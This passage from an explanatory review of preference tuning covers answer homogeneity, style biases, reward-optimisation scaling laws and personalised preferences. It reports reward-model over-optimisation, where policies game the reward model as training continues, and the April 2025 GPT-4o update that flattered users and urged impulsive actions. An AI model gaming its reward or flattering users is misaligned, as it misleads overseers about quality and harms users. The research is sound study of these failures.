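Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of this narrowing, *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,070 open-ended questions that people had put to a chatbot, such as requests for ideas or pieces of writing, and chose 100 for detailed tests. They tested more than 70 models, reporting 25 in detail, and sampled 50 answers per question from each model. They then turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the embeddings were.

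In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Settings designed to increase variety helped only a little, and 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, nearly all of them compared time to either a river or a weaver.

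Randomly paired answers had similarity scores between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues caution that this is not a baseline for answers to the same question, which share a subject whoever writes them. In a cruder test, AlgorithmWatch's *Are all LLMs the same* compared lists of 100 events. Two lists from ChatGPT had 18 events in common on average, while a ChatGPT list and a Gemini list had 14. Most of the events therefore differed, but switching to another company's model added little variety.

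Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people judge each item in a large set of answers and pairs of answers, for 31,250 judgments in all. They compared these with scores from six leading reward models and with other automatic ratings. The automatic scores tracked people's average ratings less well when answers were similar in quality or people disagreed about them. Part of this drop is expected, because nearly equal ratings leave little variation to predict. The gaps between scores still matter because training magnifies any gap, even between answers people like equally.

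*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports that a popular reward model, comparing answers about the best season of the year, predicted an 85% preference for "Fall" over "Summer". It also predicted a 68% preference for "Fall" over "Autumn", which is the same season. If the reference model used "Fall" and "Autumn" equally often and β were 0.1, the best policy would produce "Fall" rather than "Autumn" 99.9% of the time.

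Across 150 test pairs, this reward model's predictions correlated at 0.80 with people's estimated preferences for questions with one correct answer, but at only 0.57 for questions with several. These numbers are rough because three annotators estimated the preferences by guessing how ten people would vote. Padmakumar and colleagues then trained a version to produce smaller score gaps where simulated annotators disagreed. The correlation for questions with several correct answers rose to 0.63, and the predicted preference for "Fall" over "Autumn" fell to 52%.

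### The house style

Many chatbots write long answers with bulleted lists and key phrases in bold, and preference data can encourage this style. Lambert lists wordiness and formatting habits among the biases that pass from annotators' choices into models, and adds that developers can detect and reduce these two more easily than most. Lambert also lists prefix bias, where the opening of an answer influences the annotator's choice too much.

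The formula shows how a slight preference among annotators could become a strong tendency in the model. Suppose that, when two answers have the same content, annotators choose the one with a list 55% of the time. If the reference model uses lists half the time and β is 0.1, the best policy uses them 88% of the time. Style is probably also easier to learn than substance, because lists and bold text can appear in answers to almost any question, while a fact about laptops is relevant to only a few.

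Calling the effect of style a "bias" can mislead, because some of it may be genuine preference. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots' answers, notes that the two are hard to separate. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang et al., 2025) identifies style as one of the features that divide annotators, and finds that standard Bradley–Terry reward models don't account for such divisions. Removing the effect of style from the scores would therefore help people who dislike lists, but serve those who want them somewhat less well.

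### Narrowing from other stages of training

Preference tuning is only one cause of the similarity between answers. *Artificial Hivemind* does not settle the causes, but suggests that models from different companies may resemble each other because they share training data or learn from text written by other models. According to *Verbalized Sampling*, instruction tuning can reduce variety before preference tuning begins, because the model may fit the example answers too closely. The fixed template that marks the turns of a conversation can reduce variety further.

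Preference data may not be the only reason models settle on one answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports tests in which models should have chosen evenly among several options but gave the same one more than 94% of the time. In some tests, the favoured option was over a million times likelier than another, a gap too large for users to overcome by adjusting the randomness settings. The paper traces the failure to training that teaches models to follow instructions.

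*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models, including Gemini 3.1, Claude 4.6 and Qwen 3.6. Nearly all of them settled on the same choice in several tasks about social identity. Most also favoured "Maybe" over "Yes" and "No", and the label C over other labels. They differed on visual patterns, with Gemini preferring regular ones and Claude slightly irregular ones. These results show that narrowing persists in 2026 models. They don't show how much it affects ordinary answers, because choosing between arbitrary options is very different from giving advice.

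RLVR can also narrow a model's output, although under the formula it need not. If every correct solution earns the same reward, the best policy keeps correct solutions in the same proportions as the reference model. But in practice, the model learns only from the solutions it happens to produce. *PRISM* (2026) describes how improvement stalls once a model's attempts become too similar, because the rewards then go to variants of one solution. In its experiments on mathematics and code, models that started from standard instruction tuning lost variety in this way, while models first trained to produce several different correct solutions on request kept more of it.

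## Why more preference training stops helping

Preference tuning can stop improving a chatbot for at least four reasons. The policy may have reached the optimum of its training objective. Each new comparison or training step may add less than the one before. The policy may have begun to exploit errors in the reward model. The labels may also be too inconsistent for any reward model to predict them better. A developer can partly tell these causes apart by watching what happens as training continues.

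| Cause | What the developer sees | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Target reached | More training changes nothing | A different target, or a lower β |
| Shrinking returns | Each tenfold increase in data adds a little | Far more data |
| Over-optimisation | The reward model's score rises while answers get worse | Stopping earlier, or a more accurate reward model |
| Inconsistent labels | The reward model's accuracy on new labels stops rising | More careful labels, or information about who gave them |

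Raschka's explanation is that the model has reached the target because it has learned the average preferred answer. Karpathy instead describes over-optimisation, in which the model learns to game the reward model.

Preference training can stop helping because it has reached its target. For a fixed reward model and β, there is a single best policy, and further training can't improve on it. But the developer set that stopping point by choosing β, and a lower β would let the reward model's score rise again. This kind of levelling off is therefore weak evidence that no better answers exist.

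### How much a set of comparisons can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how far a given number of comparisons can improve a policy. They found that the gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(min(log M, K))

M is the number of comparisons, and K is the KL budget, the largest KL divergence from the reference model that the developer allows. Raising K has much the same effect as lowering β. The smaller of K and log M sets the limit. If K is smaller, extra comparisons don't help because the policy can't move far enough from the reference model to use them. If log M is smaller, extra optimisation doesn't help because the comparisons don't contain enough information about which answers are best.

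The proof uses a simplified world with a large stock of possible answers. The true quality of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer suitable with probability p, and the policy has to choose a suitable one. The reference model chooses without any knowledge of quality, so its answers have an average quality of μ. The gain, Δ, is the amount by which the trained policy's average exceeds μ. Aouad and colleagues prove that

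Δ ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

**The limit from K.** Let R be the quality of the chosen answer. Under the reference model, R behaves like one draw from the bell curve, so for any positive number t, the average of exp(t(R − μ)) is at most exp(t²σ²/2). A standard inequality from information theory links the two policies. It states that the trained policy's average of any quantity f is at most K plus the logarithm of the reference model's average of exp(f). Setting f to t(R − μ) and dividing by t gives

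Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every positive t, so the tightest limit comes from the t that minimizes the right-hand side. This t is √(2K)/σ, which makes each term σ√(K/2) and their sum σ√(2K).

**The limit from M** arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The labels contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best suitable answer that annotators compared. Let Z be that answer's lead over μ, or zero if no suitable compared answer exceeds μ. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers suit the prompt, so the average of exp(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms gives the same expression as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and the same choice of t completes the proof.

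The logarithm appears because the highest of many random draws rises slowly as the number of draws grows. For example, the tallest person in a city of 600,000 is usually only slightly taller than the tallest in a city of 60,000.

The upper limit might be far above what is achievable, so Aouad and colleagues also give a method that gets close to it. They take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair once, which uses up the M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. To stay within the KL budget, the policy draws a random group of at most e^K suitable answers from this ranking and gives the best one. If the labels are noisy, the method ranks answers by the share of comparisons they won, which is the Borda count again. For large M and K, its gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit.

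The limit rises slowly as comparisons are added. If K is ample and p is 1, the gain can't exceed 5.16σ with 300,000 comparisons. With 3 million, the limit is 5.59σ, about 8% higher. Another tenfold increase, to 30 million, would raise the limit by about 7%.

### Testing the law with an AI judge

Aouad and colleagues tested the law on real language models, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. They took 1,000 prompts that people had sent to a public chatbot-comparison site and used a small Qwen model to generate 600 answers to each. The 70-billion-parameter model then compared 300 separate pairs of answers per prompt, or 300,000 pairs in all. The team trained smaller reward models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on subsets of 600 or more of these comparisons.

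For each of 128 new prompts, each reward model chose the best of N answers, with N as high as 8,192. The judge scored the choices, and the team recorded each reward model's highest average score across all values of N. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. The √(log M) curve also fit the larger reward models well, accounting for 97% to 99% of the variation. The fit held when the team replaced best-of-N with the theoretical best policy, approximated by reweighting the sampled answers.

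The exact shape of the curve is less certain than its slow growth. A curve based on log M, without the square root, accounted for 99.0% of the variation in the smallest model's peaks. When the team added noise to the judge's labels, the variation explained by √(log M) fell to about 95% or 96%, and log M fitted marginally better for the smallest model. In the noiseless tests with the two larger models, √(log M) fitted significantly better. The judge's scores did not follow a neat bell curve on the four prompts the team examined, so the law seems to hold even when its assumptions are not exactly met. Aouad and colleagues did not test it with human labels or by training a policy.

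Experiments that did train policies also found diminishing returns. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) report in *Does RLHF Scale?* that sampling more answers per prompt helped at first but soon stopped helping, and that larger reward models brought modest gains. Larger policies gained less from RLHF when the reward model stayed the same. Overall, extra compute improved performance less than it does in pretraining.

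### When more optimisation makes answers worse

Over-optimisation makes extra training harmful, not just wasteful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), the study Lambert mentioned on the podcast, measured this effect. It treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, as the truth. It then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels and optimised policies against them.

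The smaller model's score kept rising during optimisation, while the gold score rose and later fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold score with two formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

- Best-of-N: gain = d · (c₁ − c₂ · d)
- Reinforcement learning: gain = d · (c₁ − c₂ · log d)

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the reward model. In the best-of-N formula, the gain peaks when d is c₁/(2c₂). At twice that distance the gain is zero, so the policy is no better than when it started. Gao and colleagues derived this formula from tests with N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for N up to 60,000.

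Random error alone would not produce such a fall. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting high-scoring answers then still raises true quality, though by less than the score. If noise and quality vary equally, true quality rises half as much. True quality never falls under these assumptions, so Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise doesn't fit the assumptions or other kinds of error are involved. One such error would be consistently scoring long answers too highly, which the policy can exploit repeatedly.

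Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Four passes through the same data instead of one made no difference to the gold score, but four times as much data improved it substantially. The KL penalty made the run settle sooner, much as stopping early would, but did not raise the policy's gold score at a given distance from its starting point. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

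DPO has the same problem even though it trains no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality and found that the formula that fits reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods. Correcting the objective for answer length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

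A test with human labels also found a growing gap between reward scores. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes splitting a preference dataset in two, training a reward model on each half, and optimising policies against one of the models. The two models gave the policies similar scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used to train the policies gave them higher scores than the other model. Both halves came from the same dataset, so the gap was probably due to errors particular to one half.

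### Fifteen million forum votes

The experiments with AI judges don't show whether more human data would keep improving a reward model. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this at an unusually large scale in *WorldPM*. They collected 15 million pairs of replies from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and treated the reply with more net upvotes as preferred. They trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these pairs and measured how well the models predicted judgments from other sources.

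The results depended on the kind of test:

- **Adversarial tests** contain answers with planted errors, or well-written answers that miss the point. Models of every size kept improving with more data.
- **Objective tests** have known correct answers, in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The 72-billion-parameter model improved steadily on all of them, the 7-billion model on some, and the smallest on none.
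- **Subjective tests** ask which answer people, or GPT-4 following guidelines, prefer. Improvement soon stopped at every size, and some results got worse.

Wang and colleagues suspect that style explains much of the difference. Early in training, the reward model relied heavily on length. It was right about 82% of the time when forum users preferred the longer reply, but only 57% of the time when they preferred the shorter one. With more data, it slowly improved where users preferred the shorter reply and stayed as accurate where they preferred the longer one, so its predictions depended less on style. But visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, often favour replies for their style, and so does GPT-4. A reward model that relies less on style may therefore agree with them less, even if it judges content better.

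To check this, the team adjusted the results for length, headings, lists and bold text. The largest model then beat the 7-billion-parameter model on the human judgments but remained slightly behind on GPT-4's. More training data still brought no improvement, which Wang and colleagues call an open question. Style is an especially weak explanation for the lack of improvement on HelpSteer2, one of the three subjective tests, because trained annotators produced its labels under strict quality control and adjusting for style hardly changed the results.

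The choice of grader also affects when improvement seems to stop. When the 72-billion-parameter model chose the best of 256 answers, its results on the AlpacaEval benchmark peaked after 600,000 training pairs, but its results on Arena-Hard kept improving up to 10 million. Both benchmarks use an AI grader, but Arena-Hard's grading instructions include conciseness, while AlpacaEval's only criterion is which answer people would like best.

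Differences between people could also explain the flat subjective results, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiment can't isolate this cause, because the reward models were trained on forum votes and tested on other people's judgments. The flat curve shows that more forum votes don't help predict those judgments, but more labels from the people who made them might. The team also trained WorldPM further on ordinary preference datasets. The largest model correctly predicted 66.7% of Chatbot Arena judgments after training on about 7,000 comparisons, and 68.9% after training on a different set of about 800,000. The two sets also differ in quality and subject, but a gain of about two points from a hundredfold increase in data fits with shrinking returns.

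### Accuracy and usefulness

Inconsistent labels may partly explain why these accuracies stay below 70%. If 60% of annotators prefer one answer, a reward model that doesn't know who is judging can correctly predict at most 60% of their choices for that pair. Annotators often disagree, so the highest possible accuracy over a whole dataset may be well below 100%.

But a trained policy can keep improving even when accuracy is limited. In the noisy version of their experiment, Aouad and colleagues changed labels at random so that 33.6% of them contradicted the judge's scores. Even a perfect copy of the judge would have matched only 66.4% of the labels. The quality of the best answers still rose with more comparisons, because random errors tend to cancel out.

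Lasting differences between people don't cancel out this way. If buyers are split 60 to 40 over two laptops, a reward model trained on more of their labels learns that split more precisely, but still doesn't learn which laptop a particular buyer needs.

### Training on checkable problems also levels off

Raschka and Lambert contrasted this with RLVR. The plot Lambert described comes from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) and shows the o1 model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition. The finished model solved 74% of the 2024 problems with one attempt at each, and GPT-4o solved 12%. Human graders strongly preferred an early version, o1-preview, to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but did not prefer it for some language tasks.

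Later experiments found that these gains level off too. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU hours to study RLVR on mathematics problems. They describe the share of held-out problems that a model solves, R, after an amount of compute C as

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share at the start, and A is a ceiling that the curve approaches but never reaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. If B is 2, a run achieves 80% of the possible gain at twice C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid, so compute beyond that adds almost nothing. In the longest run, which took 100,000 GPU hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half.

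The ceiling applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, and developers can raise it. In one test, computing the model's last layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model and more room for reasoning also raised it. Many other choices, such as how to normalise the rewards, mainly affected how quickly a run approached its ceiling.

A supply of harder problems matters for a related reason. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Lambert explained that these algorithms compare a model's attempts at the same problem with one another. If every attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing from the comparison. Khatri and colleagues' ScaleRL recipe therefore drops any problem the model already solves at least 90% of the time.

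Newer results are mixed. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted two kinds of curve to RLVR runs with a 14-billion-parameter model, one a straight line against the logarithm of compute and the other levelling off at a ceiling. They then nearly doubled the compute. A run on mathematics alone stayed close to the straight line, while a run that also included programming problems began to bend towards a ceiling. The two curves are nearly identical over a short range, so a straight line in a published plot doesn't rule out a ceiling. Cheng and colleagues also note that Meta reported straight-line gains in training scores for its Muse Spark model in April 2026. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) links saturation to a loss of variety in a model's attempts, and proposes setting the amount of variety on a schedule.

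The curves for preference data and RLVR compute are therefore more similar than the podcast discussion suggests. The limit that Aouad and colleagues derived rises by 0.47σ between 30,000 and 300,000 comparisons, by 0.43σ with the next tenfold increase and by 0.40σ with the one after that. These gains are nearly constant, much like the gain per tenfold increase in o1's plot.

The larger difference is that extending an RLVR run takes compute and harder problems, whereas extending preference tuning tenfold takes ten times as many comparisons, which are slow and expensive to collect from people. If the number of comparisons stays fixed, extra compute can only use up more of the KL budget, which stops helping once K passes roughly log M. Lambert's advice against giving RLHF ten times the compute is therefore sound, even though a scaling law for comparisons now exists.

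### Whether averaging is the cause

Raschka's explanation depends on annotators disagreeing, because otherwise there is nothing to average over. But Gao and colleagues, and Aouad and colleagues in their main experiment, each used a single judge that always prefers the answer with the higher score. Returns still shrank, and in both experiments too much optimisation could make the answers worse. Averaging is therefore not needed to explain why improvement stops.

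This evidence favours Karpathy's explanation over Raschka's for runs that continue too long, because the gold score fell instead of staying level. Neither experiment measured the effects of disagreement, so the results don't show that it is harmless.

Averaging matters more for the height of the plateau. In the earlier example with three laptops, even the best single recommendation scored three points lower than giving each buyer the right machine. A policy that reaches its pooled target perfectly still falls those three points short, however quickly it gets there. An experiment with a single judge can't detect this loss, because the judge's preferred answer is by definition right for everyone.

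### Better reward models, fresh comparisons and rubrics

Wang and colleagues found that a better reward model can still improve a chatbot, which counts against the idea that training had already reached its target. They trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on Alibaba's own preference data, one starting from WorldPM, and used each to tune a 32-billion-parameter model. With the WorldPM version, the tuned model's score rose from 73.5 to 78.1 for creative writing and from 61.2 to 66.2 for following instructions. Its scores on two public benchmarks, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, were already high and hardly changed. Creative writing improved even though WorldPM's own accuracy on subjective tests had stopped improving. But AI models graded the answers, so the scores may not match what users would prefer.

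Fresh comparisons address a different problem: the policy's answers drift away from those the reward model was trained on. By comparing the policy's current answers, annotators can correct errors in the reward model that the policy has begun to exploit. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* describes updating the reward models and policies weekly and having annotators evaluate each new policy.

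The law from Aouad and colleagues does not cover this process well because it assumes that the developer chooses all the pairs in advance, and that knowing one answer is good gives no information about similar answers. In practice, a policy that has learned to write better answers gives annotators better candidates to compare in the next round. Repeated rounds might therefore achieve more than a single large batch with the same total number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues leave that question to future work.

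New data can also make a model worse. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising the share of newly collected training data from 10% to 20% or 50% noticeably reduced performance. The paper suggests that good training prompts are scarce. If so, the choice of prompts may matter more than their number.

Developers can also rely less on a single overall judgment. Wang and colleagues describe how developers now use rules to reward mathematics and code, and retrieved documents to check facts, which leaves the reward model to score mainly subjective qualities. Rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain, extend this approach to questions without one correct answer. A rubric for laptop advice might give points for accurate prices and for asking what the buyer will use the machine for, a useful question that annotators might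 have marked down for delaying the answer. But somebody still has to choose the items and their weights, and a policy can learn to satisfy the wording of a rubric without giving better advice.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Over-optimisation is easiest to measure in an experiment with a gold judge. A company with a public chatbot has no such judge, so the problem can go unnoticed, as it did at OpenAI in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

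The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. It also found cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

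OpenAI has not published reward curves for the update, so outsiders cannot confirm how much each change contributed. Its account fits the pattern of over-optimisation and does not involve disagreement between users. The ratings came from ChatGPT's own users, but even recent data from the right people can still mislead a developer about whether an answer helped them if it records whether they liked the answer at the time.

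The tests before release had the same weakness. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Its standard evaluations also looked good, but none of the ones used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong. It has since committed to blocking a release over problems of behaviour or personality, even when user tests look good.

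## Why one person's preferences are hard to recover from comparisons

A 60:40 split among annotators can mean that people want different things, or that each person's choice varies from one occasion to the next. Pooled comparisons look the same in both cases, but personalised answers help only if the differences between people are stable. A developer needs several choices from the same person to tell the cases apart. Most preference datasets contain only a few per person, and some don't record who made them.

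### Two populations with identical data

Suppose annotators choose between answers a and b. In an undecided population, each person picks answer a with probability 60%. In a divided population, 60% of people always pick a and 40% always pick b. In both cases, answer a wins 60% of the pooled comparisons.

A chatbot that always gives answer a matches the person's choice 60% of the time in both populations. If it knew each person's habits, it could match every choice in the divided population. It would still match only 60% of choices in the undecided population, because there are no individual habits to learn.

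Asking the same person twice distinguishes the two populations. An undecided person picks a both times with probability 0.36 and b both times with probability 0.16, so their two choices agree 52% of the time. In the divided population, a person's two choices always agree. Comparing different people's choices can't distinguish the populations, because two strangers agree 52% of the time in both.

Real populations probably lie somewhere in between. Let q be the probability that a particular person picks a. That person gives the same answer twice with probability q² + (1 − q)². Averaging this over everybody and subtracting the agreement rate between different people gives

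same-person agreement − different-person agreement = 2 · Var(q)

Var(q), the variance of q, measures how much people differ. It is 0 in the undecided population and 0.24 in the divided one, which accounts for the 48-point gap between 52% and 100%. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves the same identity in slightly different notation.

The table adds two populations in which *a* also wins 60% of pooled comparisons. In the mixed population, 60% of people pick *a* 90% of the time, and the other 40% pick it 15% of the time. In the mostly indifferent population, 20% of people always pick *a*, and the other 80% have no preference and pick it half the time.

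| Population | Same person agrees when asked twice | Best single answer matches choices | Best personal answers match choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 52% | 60% | 60% |
| Mostly indifferent | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Mixed | 79% | 60% | 88% |
| Divided | 100% | 60% | 100% |

Asking people to make the same comparison twice can show that they differ from one another, but not that they want different answers. In the mostly indifferent population, people agree with themselves more often than with strangers, yet personalisation gains nothing because nobody prefers answer b.

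Saravanan and colleagues address this by letting annotators abstain. They prove that a 60:40 split in anonymous forced choices is compatible with any rate of "no preference" from zero to 80%. Abstentions reveal that rate, and repeated questions reveal how much people's preferences differ. A developer needs to know both to decide whether to follow the majority, personalise the answer or ask for more information. In simulations, a rule based on anonymous choices alone chose among these three actions little better than chance, while a rule that also used repeats and abstentions reliably chose the right one. Because the simulated annotators behaved exactly as the theory assumes, these tests confirm the mathematics but provide no evidence about real people.

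Real annotators may remember their first choice and repeat it to seem consistent, which would make random choices look like lasting preferences. Measuring agreement precisely also takes many repeated questions. With 100, the standard error is about five percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish the undecided population from the mixed one, but not reliably from the mostly indifferent one.

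### Choosing among three answers

A developer can also learn about differences between people by changing how many answers they choose from. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) compares what a single choice between two answers reveals with what a single choice among three reveals. The paper assumes that each person has user weights, which are numbers for how much they value each feature of an answer, such as length or warmth. The person scores an answer by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results.

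Choices between two answers can hide even extreme disagreement. Suppose half the population has a certain set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite weights. If an answer leads its rival by t points for one half, it trails by t points for the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the share of people who choose it is

½ · σ(t) + ½ · σ(−t) = ½

because σ(t) and σ(−t) always add up to 1. Every comparison therefore splits evenly, just as it would if nobody cared about any of the features. With one comparison per person, even an unlimited number of people would not reveal the difference.

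Asking people to pick the best of three options can reveal disagreement that pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose a powerful laptop scores +1 on a single feature, a light one scores −1 and a compromise scores 0. Half of buyers give this feature a weight of 2, and the other half give it −2. Buyers split evenly between any two of the laptops, just as they would if they were all indifferent. But when they pick the best of all three, 44% choose the powerful laptop, 44% the light one and only 12% the compromise. Indifferent buyers would choose each laptop a third of the time, so the compromise's low share shows that buyers are polarised.

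Chidambaram and colleagues derive the general result from a 2012 theorem by Jeremy Fox and colleagues. If many people each choose once from at least three answers, their choices determine the full distribution of user weights. For this to hold, the answers must vary enough in every feature, the answers people see must not depend on their preferences, and extreme weights must be rare enough. People's choices must also follow the three-way version of the Bradley–Terry model. If that model is wrong, the compromise's low share could have another explanation, such as a general dislike of compromises.

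The theorem is about recovering the mix of preferences in a population, not the preferences of any one person. Knowing the mix makes individual choices easier to interpret. In the laptop example, a buyer who picks the powerful machine almost certainly belongs to the group that values power. But if answers differed in dozens of features, one choice would reveal little about how much a person values most of them.

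Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and had each user choose once between short descriptions of behaviour. Their method sorted the users into types and trained a model for each type. Using three-way instead of two-way choices modestly raised its accuracy in predicting the preferences of the two opposed personalities, from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4%, but slightly lowered it for the third, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models given every user's true type reached between 71% and 77%, so the method missed most of the possible improvement.

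Two-way comparisons are enough to recover a person's preferences if that person makes enough of them. Chidambaram and colleagues show that a person's feature weights can be worked out from their choice probabilities if the person has made at least as many suitably different comparisons as there are features. In practice, the person must make many more, because a single choice doesn't show how likely they were to make it. The paper's statement that two-way comparisons are "fundamentally insufficient" therefore applies when each person makes only one.

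Some developers already collect richer data than single comparisons but discard the extra information. For example, InstructGPT's contractors ranked several answers at once, but standard reward fitting treats each pair in a ranking as an independent comparison.

### What linked labels add

Knowing that two labels came from the same person helps even a developer who wants one model for everybody. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) study how to train a single policy that maximises mean utility across different types of user. They extend the earlier proofs that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal mean utility, showing that this holds for any smooth relationship between utility and choice.

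In the mixed population, pooled choices understate a's average lead over b. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people who pick a 90% of the time value it 2.20 points more than b, and people who pick it 15% of the time value it 1.73 points less. Averaged over the population, a leads by 0.62 points. A person with exactly that lead would pick a 65% of the time, but the population picks it only 60% of the time. This error arises because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens out at high probabilities, so a strong preference adds little more to the vote than a moderate one. The size of the error depends on how much people differ, which anonymous data don't show.

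Linked labels let a developer estimate that difference. In the mixed population, the same person picks a twice 49.5% of the time, while two strangers both pick a 36% of the time (0.6²). The difference, 0.135, is the variance of q. Shirali and colleagues convert this into an approximate variance in utility and use it to correct DPO. Annotators don't have to answer the same question twice, because a model trained on each person's answers to pairs of different questions can estimate the result of repeating one. In a small simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured answers in the middle, while the corrected version favoured the answers with the highest mean utility.

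Much richer data have a surprising limitation. Suppose one representative of every type labels each pair of answers. Since σ(t)/σ(−t) equals exp(t), multiplying across types gives

P(all choose a) / P(all choose b) = exp(sum of a's leads over b)

The sum of the types' leads is the mean lead times the number of types, so cases where every type agrees are enough to recover mean utility exactly. Shirali and colleagues build a training loss that uses only those cases. They also prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and reaches the right result must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. If ten types were each equally likely to pick either answer, they would agree on only about 0.2% of pairs.

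In a test on Anthropic's HH-RLHF prompts, Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of user who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Training on unanimous labels raised agreement with mean utility from 89.6% to 93.9% for the reward model and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. To get these labels, the team kept drawing simulated choices until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real annotators. They suggest that training a reward model for each type and averaging the scores may be more practical. That avoids discarding data, but requires learning each type's preferences first.

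### When users are varied enough to learn from

Learning what one person wants usually involves learning from other people which features of an answer matter. Suppose people are choosing between laptops, and they all weigh battery life and memory in the same ratio. Their choices show only how laptops score on that one combination, so a developer cannot use them to advise a buyer who weighs the two differently.

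In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) states this idea as a formal condition. Kang assumes that all users share the same features, which the developer has to learn, and that each user gives those features their own weights. The developer knows who made each choice. Roughly, users' weights must differ enough to reveal any error in the learned features that would change some user's best answer. The condition holds if the weights vary in every direction, so that every combination of features matters to at least one user.

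Kang measures performance by regret, the total value lost when users don't get their best answer. If the diversity condition holds, a simple method that repeatedly refits the model and favours the answers the model scores highest has bounded regret, however long it runs. For a fixed dataset, halving the remaining error takes only a constant number of extra comparisons. If the condition fails, regret grows at least logarithmically with the number of comparisons for every method in a broad class.

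The proof that diversity is necessary may establish less than it seems to, because Kang also assumes that each user has a single best answer that leads all the others by a minimum margin, and that the set of possible reward models is suitably limited. The theorem for fixed datasets obtains its fast rate from these conditions alone, without listing diversity as an assumption, so they may already exclude many of the cases in which diversity would fail.

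The result also doesn't guarantee that learning will be quick in practice. Kang's main simulation had 10 users and ran for 400,000 comparisons, or about 40,000 per user. Most mistakes came early in the run, but the largest datasets of real preferences contain fewer than 100 comparisons from a typical person.

### How often annotators disagree

Measured disagreement depends on how researchers ask the question and count the answers. Zhang et al., whose *Diverging Preferences* identified style as a source of division, examined two datasets with several judgments of each pair:

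- **MultiPref** has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four annotators compared each pair and could declare a tie or say whether their preference was slight or significant.
- **HelpSteer2** has about 12,000 pairs. Between three and five annotators scored each answer separately for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, and the difference between the scores gives the preference.

Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures leave out pairs where everyone's preference was slight or tied. Strong disagreement, where each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it, was more common in HelpSteer2 (15% of pairs) than in MultiPref (11%).

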